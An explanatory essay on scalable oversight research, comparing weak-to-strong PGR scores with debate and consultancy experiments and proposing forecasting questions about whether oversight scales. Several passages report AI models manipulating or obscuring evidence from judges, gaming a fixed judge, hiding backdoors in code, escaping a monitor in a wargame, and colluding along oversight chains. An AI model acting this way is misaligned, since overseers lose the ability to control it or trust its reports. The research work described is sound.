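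*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models as judges. A judge had to choose between two answers to each question, on nine tasks of 128 questions each. Sometimes the judge answered alone. In consultancy, a stronger model argued for one answer and the judge could question it. In debate, two copies of the stronger model argued for opposing answers.

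Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. This is a weak comparison, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time and the judge never heard the other side. Debate clearly improved on judges answering alone only when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. Even then, judges did better when they read the article themselves. An earlier study by Khan and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for models and from 60% to 88% for people, but its judges couldn't read the text either.

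When judges and debaters had the same information, the benefit of debate depended on the capability gap between them. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with a debate than without one. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better, and the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not statistically significant. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse. Judges therefore seem to need enough ability to follow the arguments, but not so much that they gain nothing from them. Stronger debaters raised accuracy slightly, mainly on tasks where the judge depended on them for information.

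Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In consultancy, judges were about as convinced by wrong answers as by right ones. In debate, they were much better at noticing wrong answers, although they also rejected more right ones. PGR doesn't measure how well judges notice wrong answers, which is the ability that matters most for oversight.

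Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that human judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% with a human consultant. When they compared human debaters with less skilled AI ones, greater skill made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. About half of the consultancy errors happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more capable consultant would presumably do better.

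*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes models that learned to win over a judge. Models trained to debate used more evidence from the text as they improved, while those trained as consultants repeated themselves more and found arguments that worked on that particular judge but not on other models. A PGR experiment can't reveal this kind of exploitation.

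The most recent results come from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). In its version of debate, one model proposes an answer, a second copy decides whether to agree and explains why, and a weaker judge accepts or rejects the answer. An update, *When does debate help a weak judge*, added mathematics to the code and logic tasks. In the update, debate beat consultancy by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points of accuracy in five of eight comparisons, and the other three showed no clear difference.

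Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checks what the critic claims. One of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, often checked the answer itself when there was no critic, but mostly summarized the arguments when there was one. Even a successful judge, Qwen3.5-35B, depended heavily on the critic. Its recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, though the critic presumably made its mistakes on harder questions.

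A commenter on the update objected that a critic allowed to agree is more like the grader's assistant than a debate opponent. The researchers accepted that their set-up was not adversarial. Their results are evidence that a second opinion can help a weak judge, but they don't show what happens when the strong model acts to make the judge fail.

### Whether the truth earns a higher score

Judge accuracy can be high even without any oversight. Suppose a judge accepts every answer a model gives. If 90% of the answers are correct, the judge is right 90% of the time, but it would also have accepted any deliberately false answer.

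Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed a measure that exposes this failure. The agent score difference (ASD) compares what a model earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for a false one:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that. They come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, ASD is about 0.29, and the model scores slightly higher when it argues for the true answer. If the judge becomes more sceptical of false arguments and p(false) drops to 0.2, ASD rises to 1.39. The judge that accepts everything gives a probability of 1 in both cases, so its ASD is 0.

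In a small experiment with 100 grade-school math problems, GPT-4o mini judged five stronger systems, some of which had a calculator. Debate had the highest ASD. Consultancy had a lower ASD than having the judge decide without hearing from the stronger model. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspected this was because conversation gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. Showing the judge a single argument, which resembles ordinary RLHF, was no better than showing it nothing.

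ASD also rose with the debaters' persuasiveness, which is encouraging for debate between more capable models. But the false arguments came from models instructed to argue for the wrong answer, and a model that lies for its own purposes might be more convincing. Researchers also need to know the true answer to calculate ASD, so, like PGR, it can't be measured directly on work that nobody can check.

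### Ratings for overseers and the systems they oversee

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* treats oversight as a contest that either side can win. It gives each model two Elo ratings in each of four games, one as the overseer and one as the system that tries to defeat oversight. The ratings predict how often the overseer wins:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

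With equal ratings, the chance is 50%. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

The study then relates each model's rating in a game to its general capability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The relationship is piecewise linear. Below some level of general capability, a model can't play the game properly and its game rating stays flat. Above that level, the game rating rises in a straight line until the model plays so well that further capability makes no difference.

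For example, suppose a game rating stays at 900 up to a general rating of 1000, then rises by half a point for each general point until 1300. A model with a general rating of 1200 would have a game rating of 1000, and every model above 1300 would have 1050. A trend measured between 1000 and 1300 would therefore predict game ratings above 1300 poorly. The study found this flat-rising-flat pattern in a simple counting game, but not every oversight game showed all three parts.

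In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret enemy. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, one model hides malicious behavior in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it.

General capability helped judges in Debate and monitors in Wargames, but made little difference to their opponents. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attackers more than the inspectors. More capable attackers produced working backdoors more often, but were no better at hiding them.

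The study used these trends to predict how often chained oversight would succeed, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each step. Three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed about 51% of the time.

With a total gap of 400 points in general rating, and the best number of steps for each game, the predicted success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. They fell further for stronger systems. Debate's much higher rate is barely better than chance, because a judge that picks a side at random already wins half the time.

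If the overseen system has the advantage even when both models are equally capable, a single step is best, because each extra step is another chance for oversight to fail. The predictions assume that the straight lines continue without leveling off and that the steps are independent. The steps would not be independent if a model that had evaded its overseer deliberately let the next model evade oversight too, as it might.

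These predictions are much bleaker than those of the earlier chain model based on PGR, where a shortfall could settle at a stable level. The difference comes mainly from what counts as failure. A reward model that is a few points less accurate than it could be is still useful, and later training may improve it, but there may be no later step if a system escapes its overseer.

### When PGR and direct tests disagree

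Suppose a supervisor reviews code with 70% accuracy, makes scattered mistakes, and labels examples for a student whose ceiling is 90%. The student averages out most of the mistakes and reaches 88%, which gives a PGR of 0.9.

The developer then asks the same supervisor to review 1,000 programs written by the strong model, each with an explanation of why it is correct. In this example, 100 of the programs have a serious fault. The explanations are persuasive, so the supervisor accepts 90% of the sound programs and 85% of the faulty ones, which means it catches only 15 faulty programs. Its accuracy has risen to 82.5%, but only because most of the programs are sound. If the acceptance rates are used as the judge's probabilities, ASD is only 0.06.

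The developer could let the student review the programs instead, but its 88% on ordinary examples doesn't show how well it would resist a model that is trying to fool it.

PGR can also be high when the student has learned almost nothing useful. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025), one student had a PGR of 0.70 on a dataset of preferences between chat replies. Its accuracy was 50.2%, which is about the same as guessing and too low for oversight. The supervisor had scored 48.8% and the ceiling model only 50.8%, so a gain of 1.4 points closed most of the gap.

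PGR can also be low even though oversight would work, if the supervisor is bad at labeling but good at checking. Suppose a supervisor judges mathematical proofs with 60% accuracy because it accepts any proof that looks tidy. The student learns this habit and reaches 61.5%, against a ceiling of 90%, for a PGR of 0.05. A critic then flags a suspected faulty line in each proof. The supervisor can't follow a whole proof but can check one line, so its accuracy rises to 88%. The low PGR fairly measured what the student could learn from the original labels, but it didn't show whether the supervisor could oversee the model with some help.

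Elasky and colleagues' logic puzzles come close to this case. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. As a judge of Pro's answers, Flash scored 0.72 when it saw only the answer and 0.91 with a debate, on a scale that weights recognizing right and wrong answers equally. The study did not train a student on Flash's labels, so the pair's PGR is unknown. It could be higher than Flash's low solve rate suggests, given how well the Qwen3 chess students learned from mostly wrong moves.

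### Measuring both on the same models

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) came closest to measuring PGR and oversight together. The study had Qwen 1.8B judge answers to science questions, with or without help from Qwen 7B, then trained a second copy of the 7B model on the resulting labels.

When the larger model supplied background information on each question, the supervisor's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.9% and the student's from 82.6% to 84.8%. Debate helped neither model, and after three rounds their accuracies were 66.7% and 82.2%, slightly lower than without help. Sang and colleagues thought that the small model had trouble with the long arguments, since after a debate it sometimes got questions wrong that it could answer correctly on its own.

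Assistance therefore moved the supervisor and the student in the same direction, but PGR might not have changed in that direction too. These experiments did not include a strong ceiling. With a ceiling of 92%, PGR would have fallen from 0.61 without help to 0.58 with background information, even though both models had improved. Measured from the unaided supervisor, it would have risen to 0.70.

Lang and colleagues chose the unaided supervisor as their starting point when they combined debate with weak-to-strong training. Their method has three steps:

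1. Two copies of Qwen 14B argue for opposite answers to each question over three turns.
2. Four copies of Qwen 7B learn from correct answers, each with transcripts from a different set of debates, and the average of their predictions becomes the weak label.
3. A new copy of Qwen 14B trains on these labels.

| Dataset | Unaided supervisor | Student, naive | Student, debate | Ceiling | PGR, naive | PGR, debate |
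|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Passages | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Everyday situations | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Chat preferences | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The method raised PGR on all four datasets, but accuracy rose by only 0.6 to 1.1 points because the gaps between weak and strong performance were narrow. Most of the gain depended on combining several debates. With a single supervisor, debate raised accuracy by 0.2 points on three datasets and not at all on the fourth, chat preferences. Replacing the debates with one-sided arguments gave results close to those of naive fine-tuning.

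These scores also can't show where the improvement came from. Debate may have made the labels more accurate, made their errors harder for the student to copy, or both. Reporting the accuracy of the debate-trained supervisors would help separate these effects. If they were already 92% accurate on the science questions, for instance, the student added little.

To settle whether PGR tracks oversight, a study would have to measure both on many pairs of models. For each pair, researchers would train a student on the supervisor's unaided labels and calculate PGR. The same supervisor would then judge the strong model's own answers to the same kind of questions, with the strong model arguing sometimes for the truth and sometimes against it. From these judgments, researchers would calculate ASD and the share of wrong answers the supervisor caught. GPT-2-level supervisors would be too weak for this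 test.

If pairs with a higher PGR also caught more wrong answers, researchers could use PGR in place of the slower test. Six model sizes provide only 15 pairs, so the correlation would have to exceed about 0.5 before researchers could rule out chance. The real threshold would be higher because the same models appear in several pairs. It would also help to include some supervisors that label equally accurately but differ in how easily a persuasive argument misleads them.

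## Writing a forecasting question about the score

People who disagree about how hard alignment will be have interpreted the same weak-to-strong results differently. A forecasting question about PGR can help settle the disagreement only if their views imply different answers, and some of the best-known views don't imply any answer.

### What optimists and pessimists expect

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, listed flawed labels among his reasons for expecting disaster. He argued that people who rate AI outputs make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a model that learns faithfully from their ratings learns the errors too. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, cited OpenAI's weak-to-strong results against this argument, because larger students did better with the same supervisor. He concluded that flawed labels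 will make some things go wrong but are not an obvious cause of catastrophe. The pattern he cited fits the language tasks better than chess, where students with very weak supervisors stopped improving with size.

A critic in the same online discussion replied with a rough estimate from OpenAI's graphs. The critic assumed that the supervisor is right on 60% of questions, and that the student agrees with 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. The student would then be wrong on 34% of all questions, including 28% where it gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor. The critic took this as a sign that copied errors were already the main obstacle. Another participant objected that two models trained on correct labels would also share mistakes, since some questions are hard for both.

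Knowing the strong ceiling would help decide between them. This student is right 66% of the time. If the ceiling is 72%, its PGR is 0.5, and most of its errors would remain even if it were trained on correct labels. If the ceiling is 90%, its PGR is 0.2, and weak supervision accounts for most of its errors.

The two sides also disagreed about an older experiment in which image classifiers did well despite many wrong labels. The critic pointed out that the correct label was still the most common one for each kind of image. Accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% when a wrong label became equally common. Turner answered that accuracy had started falling before that point, which a simple majority rule does not explain. Still, the clearest test of Yudkowsky's argument would use questions on which most people give the same wrong answer.

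Another participant expected that careful early stopping would keep larger students from getting worse on most tasks, but that their performance would level off because training would have to stop earlier. In that case, Turner could be right about accuracy and PGR could still fall, because the ceiling would keep rising.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns that human feedback will likely scale poorly with naive fine-tuning, but suggests that with better methods, weak supervisors may eventually elicit knowledge reliably from much stronger models, "at least for some key tasks". A low PGR with naive fine-tuning would therefore support the warning without counting against the hope for better methods. A single failure with a better method would not refute that hope either, because the paper does not predict how high PGR will go or on which tasks.

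### The Yudkowsky-Irving debate and views that predict little

In August 2026 Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, a new organization that studies the alignment of superintelligence. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that he expected the problem to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signaled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim doesn't directly imply anything about PGR, because institutions could fail to use a method that works, or find it too late.

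Irving is nevertheless skeptical of generalization. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organization, he predicted a "phase shift" as models pass human level, and said that no current data comes from beyond that point. He recalled arguing about this in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who expected models trained on good behavior to keep behaving well as they grew. Irving's work at DeepMind on a chatbot called Sparrow had made him doubtful. Sparrow had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but after the team trained it on poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems.

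His other example is from the board game Go, where a model trained against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent but loses badly to a stronger one. A model trained to please a judge of fixed strength could fail in the same way. Irving would therefore have reason to expect a good score on a fixed test to collapse under enough optimization. But he thinks a model might also pass the human level safely if it starts close enough to good behavior, so he doesn't firmly predict which way the trend will turn.

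Other pessimists expect to learn little from present scores. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the hard part of oversight begins when people can no longer check whether an answer is right. He thought models had not reached that point, because people could still understand their work by reviewing it. This view is compatible with either a rise or a fall in PGR on checkable tasks.

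Paul Christiano, who led alignment at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Someone with this view could expect good PGR scores for several years whether or not oversight eventually fails.

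### Existing forecasts

There seems to be no public forecasting question about PGR itself. The closest work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which looked for near-term events that would change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate records, and turned the events they suggested into 75 questions.

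Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. The team used these answers to calculate the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that each question would remove on average. A question about the success of superalignment scored 0.28%, the highest among ten popular questions from existing platforms. The top question from the interviews, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffective response, scored 6.34%.

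The low score may partly reflect who gave it. The superforecasters were relatively skeptical of AI risk and tended to value questions about concrete harm, while the experts put more weight on alignment. The samples were small, but the difference suggests that a result about PGR would change some people's minds much more than others'.

One of the institute's questions resembles a question about a PGR trend. It asks whether, in 2030, the largest publicly released model will do substantially worse on an important alignment benchmark than a similar model at most a tenth of its size. "Substantially worse" means three standard deviations, and surveyed experts choose the benchmark. The expert who suggested the question also required that two months of attempts to fix the problem had failed. The final question omits this condition, so it could resolve yes because of a fault that developers would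 soon fix.

Prediction platforms have asked broader questions. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. The answer depends on an announcement, which the company could make wrongly or withhold.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* before 2027 would resolve YES only for an advance about as important for alignment as the Transformer was for deep learning. Its author admitted that the criteria were subjective and promised not to bet. It would also resolve NO if the team dissolved or significantly reorganized first, so a NO wouldn't necessarily mean that the research had failed. It resolved NO on May 17, before its deadline.

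Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* depends on one well-known pessimist's opinion, so traders have to predict his standards as well as the research. Commenters also argued over whether a change in the team's research direction should already count as NO. Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align a superintelligence* was ambiguous in another way, because senior leaders might contradict one another. In that case, resolution would wait for an official statement or a clear consensus, and the question would resolve NO if neither came by 2031.

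### Tightening a loose question

The question "Will PGR exceed 0.9 on a preference task?" would have resolved yes in April 2026 on a result that did not show that oversight scales, even though the question sounds demanding and objective. AI agents reached 0.97 on chat preferences, but with one small pair of models and unlimited access to the test score.

McCaslin and colleagues' question writers looked for this problem. For each draft, they imagined cases in which the question would resolve yes although the event they cared about had not happened, and cases in which it would resolve no although the event had happened. They also considered how easy the question would be to resolve and how much effort it would require from forecasters. A PGR question needs the same checks.

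A question writer should first set a rule for which models qualify, since some may not exist yet. The rule could require, for example, one supervisor in each of two model families, and students with about 10, 100 and 1,000 times the supervisor's pretraining compute. Wen and colleagues paired a Qwen1.5 supervisor with a Qwen3 student, which had eight times as many parameters but also came from a later generation, so the size ratio understates the gap between them. The writer can then ask, "Will PGR stay above 0.6 as the student grows from 10 to 1,000 times its supervisor's compute?"

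The question still doesn't specify the task, so someone could choose one that the student already does well without training. Requiring several tasks, a minimum performance gap and a control with shuffled weak labels would prevent this. A minimum gap also limits noise. With a 20-point gap, 10,000 test questions and accuracies near 70%, the standard error of a PGR near 0.5 is about 0.03, assuming independent errors.

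A less obvious loophole is a poorly trained ceiling model, which inflates the PGR. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 78% and the ceiling model 80%, for a PGR of 0.9. If better training would have raised the ceiling to 90%, the PGR should have been 0.6. A team hoping for a high score has no reason to look for that improvement, so someone else should train the ceiling model.

The rules must also specify which labels a method may use. Using correct labels to train a filter, or to choose when to stop training, would give the student better supervision than the question is meant to allow. AI agents can search for methods, but they should finish before anyone collects the final test data.

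The question writer must next choose who resolves the question. One of the institute's questions depended on whether the researcher Joe Carlsmith said he was at least 90% confident that a certain kind of AI existed, with a panel as a backup. For PGR, a panel should be required to apply a calculation published in advance, and should use its judgment only to settle disputes about whether an experiment followed the rules. If nobody runs the experiment, the question should be void, because resolving it NO would make it partly a forecast of research funding.

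Finally, the deadline has to come early enough for the answer to be useful. The institute began its interviews with the fixed dates 2030, 2050 and 2070, but found that these did not suit people who expected rapid progress. Irving expects superintelligence within two to three years, so an answer in 2030 could come too late for him.

With these changes, the complete question reads:

*By December 31, 2027, will one training method maintain its PGR as the capability gap widens from 10 to 1,000 times?*

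- The experiment uses two model families. In each, one supervisor labels data for three base-model students with about 10, 100 and 1,000 times its pretraining compute, estimated as parameters times training tokens.
- The tasks are checking mathematical solutions, checking computer code, and choosing between chat replies on which at least four of five human annotators agree. Each has at least 10,000 test questions and a gap of at least 20 points between the supervisor and the smallest student's ceiling.
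- The developers publish one method, with all its settings, before an independent evaluator collects the test data from new sources. The method may use correct labels only to train the supervisor.
- A second team trains the ceiling models on correct labels for the same examples, including any extra training the students receive. It chooses their settings on separate data.
- The evaluator trains every model with five random seeds, averages the results and scores the test once.
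- A family and task pass if the largest student's PGR is at least 0.6, its 95% confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 0.15 from the smallest student's PGR, and shuffling the weak labels lowers the largest student's PGR by at least 0.3.
- The question resolves YES if at least five of the six combinations pass, and NO if fewer do. Later attempts do not count.
- Three people named before forecasting opens confirm that the experiment followed the rules. If no experiment qualifies, the question is void.

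Turner's reading favors YES, while expecting students to level off favors NO. The rule against a large fall is deliberately strict, so some NOs would be false alarms, because oversight could keep working with a falling PGR if students still recovered enough points in each generation.

### How much an answer should change a forecast

The value of a result depends on how much more likely it is if oversight scales than if it fails. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

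odds after a YES = odds before × (chance of YES if oversight scales / chance of YES if it fails)

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that oversight will scale. A score above 0.9 on some preference task has a probability of 0.8 if oversight scales and 0.6 if it fails. A YES resolution then multiplies the odds by 1.33, which raises the forecaster's probability from 50% to only 57%. If the stricter trend test has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, a YES resolution multiplies the odds by 3.5 and raises the forecaster's probability from 50% to 78%.

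| Question and assumption | Chance of YES if oversight scales | Chance of YES if it fails | Forecast after YES | Forecast after NO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose question | 0.80 | 0.60 | 57% | 33% |
| Trend test | 0.70 | 0.20 | 78% | 27% |
| Trend test, but failures usually appear only above human level | 0.70 | 0.60 | 54% | 43% |
| Trend test, with a 30% chance of undetected gaming | 0.79 | 0.44 | 64% | 27% |

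This forecaster learns more from the loose question when it resolves NO, because failing an easy test is more surprising than passing it. Averaged over both answers, the loose question reduces the forecast's expected squared error by about 5%, compared with about 25% for the trend test.

No dataset contains the probabilities 0.7 and 0.2. To estimate them from frequencies, researchers would need records of many attempts to oversee superhuman systems, including the PGR measured before each attempt and whether the attempt worked. Existing experiments measure how often students pass a test, but not how often they pass when oversight later fails.

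A forecaster therefore has to argue for each number. The argument for 0.2 is that a method that only imitates its supervisor should start to do worse across a 1,000-fold gap. Irving's phase shift is a reason to reject 0.2. If the trend breaks only above human level, a failing method could pass almost as often as a working one, and the third row of the table applies. The fourth row assumes that gaming would turn 30% of NOs into YESes whether or not oversight scales, which makes a YES weaker evidence but leaves the strength of a NO unchanged.

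Researchers can collect some evidence for the second number by running the test on methods they know are bad, for instance by using supervisors whose mistakes are easy to copy or students trained to hide a skill. Hubinger recommends a similar approach to alignment research in general, in which people build models with known faults to check whether a technique works. If 10 of 50 deliberately flawed set-ups passed, 0.2 would be a reasonable figure for those faults, but it might be far too low for a fault that nobody had thought to build.

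Optimists and pessimists should write down both probabilities before the experiment. If they agree on 0.7 and 0.2, a YES should raise a pessimist's estimate from 10% to 28%, while a YES on the loose question would raise it only to 13%. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) offers a suitable format, pairing a question about extinction with each of four nearer-term indicators. Forecasters could use the same format to estimate the chance that a later oversight test succeeds if the PGR question resolves YES, and the chance if it resolves NO.

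Forecasters should also predict each of the 18 PGRs in the trend test, because a single YES cannot show whether 60% or 70% was the better calibrated forecast. Eighteen PGRs give more predictions to compare with results, though they are not independent, because they share models and a training method.

### A question that a pessimist should expect to fail

The trend test uses model supervisors, whose mistakes may be harder to learn than human ones. Yudkowsky's argument about flawed labels calls for a different question:

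*By December 31, 2027, will a model trained on human labels recover at least half of the performance gap on questions that most people get wrong?*

The task could be to predict which of two things happens in a simulated physical scene, such as which of two places a moving object will land in. The simulator provides the correct answer, and the evaluator can generate new scenes that students have not read about. A pilot study would have to confirm that people share enough wrong intuitions about the scenes.

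- One person labels each of 20,000 training scenes. A student trains on these labels, using a method published in advance and no correct answers. A second team trains the ceiling on the simulator's answers for the same scenes.
- Ten other people judge each test scene. The evaluator keeps 2,000 scenes on which at least four of the first five were wrong, and uses the other five people's answers to calculate the human score.
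- The question resolves YES if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for PGR on these scenes is above 0.5. It otherwise resolves NO.
- The rules on random seeds, a single final test, the panel and void questions are the same as in the trend test.

The second group of five matters because the first group's score would be too low. The evaluator picked scenes that the first group had mostly got wrong, and their errors were partly due to bad luck.

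A pessimist who accepts Yudkowsky's argument should expect a NO, because most training labels for similar scenes will be wrong in the same way. Suppose people are right on 25% of the selected scenes and the ceiling model is right on 90%. A student that copies the majority label would do no better than the people, so its PGR would be zero or less. To reach a PGR of 0.5, it would have to be right on 57.5% of the scenes, often by disagreeing with the majority of its labels. Turner's more limited claim does not commit him to a YES, so a NO would surprise him less than a YES would surprise pessimists.

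Pessimists could still object if the question resolves YES. A model can recognize a human mistake about physics because it has learned how objects move. But when people are asked what they want, it may be impossible to tell a shared mistake from a shared preference without already knowing what they would want on reflection.

### A question about optimization

Irving's Go example suggests testing a reward model while another model trains against it:

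*By December 31, 2027, will a weakly supervised judge keep at least half of its advantage when a stronger solver trains to satisfy it?*

- The weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling model each act as judge for a separate copy of the same solver, which writes solutions to new mathematical problems. The judges never see the answer key during this training.
- All three solvers train for the same number of steps. Training continues until the supervisor's solver has fallen at least 5 points below its best accuracy, which shows that the solver has had enough training to exploit a weak judge. If this never happens, the question is void.
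- The evaluator uses the answer key to measure the solvers' accuracy and puts the results into the PGR formula. The weak score is the best accuracy that the supervisor's solver reached at any point, while the other two scores come from the end of training.
- The question resolves YES if PGR is at least 0.5 on both of two model families, with at least 10,000 test problems and a 20-point gap between the weak score and the ceiling solver's final accuracy. The trend test's rules on methods, seeds, the panel and void questions also apply.

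Using the supervisor's best score prevents a later collapse in its performance from inflating PGR. Suppose the supervisor's solver peaks at 40% and falls to 20%, the student's solver falls from 60% to 50%, and the ceiling's stays at 80%. PGR would be 0.25 using the supervisor's peak score, but 0.5 using its final score, and the question would then resolve YES even though the student's solver was getting worse.
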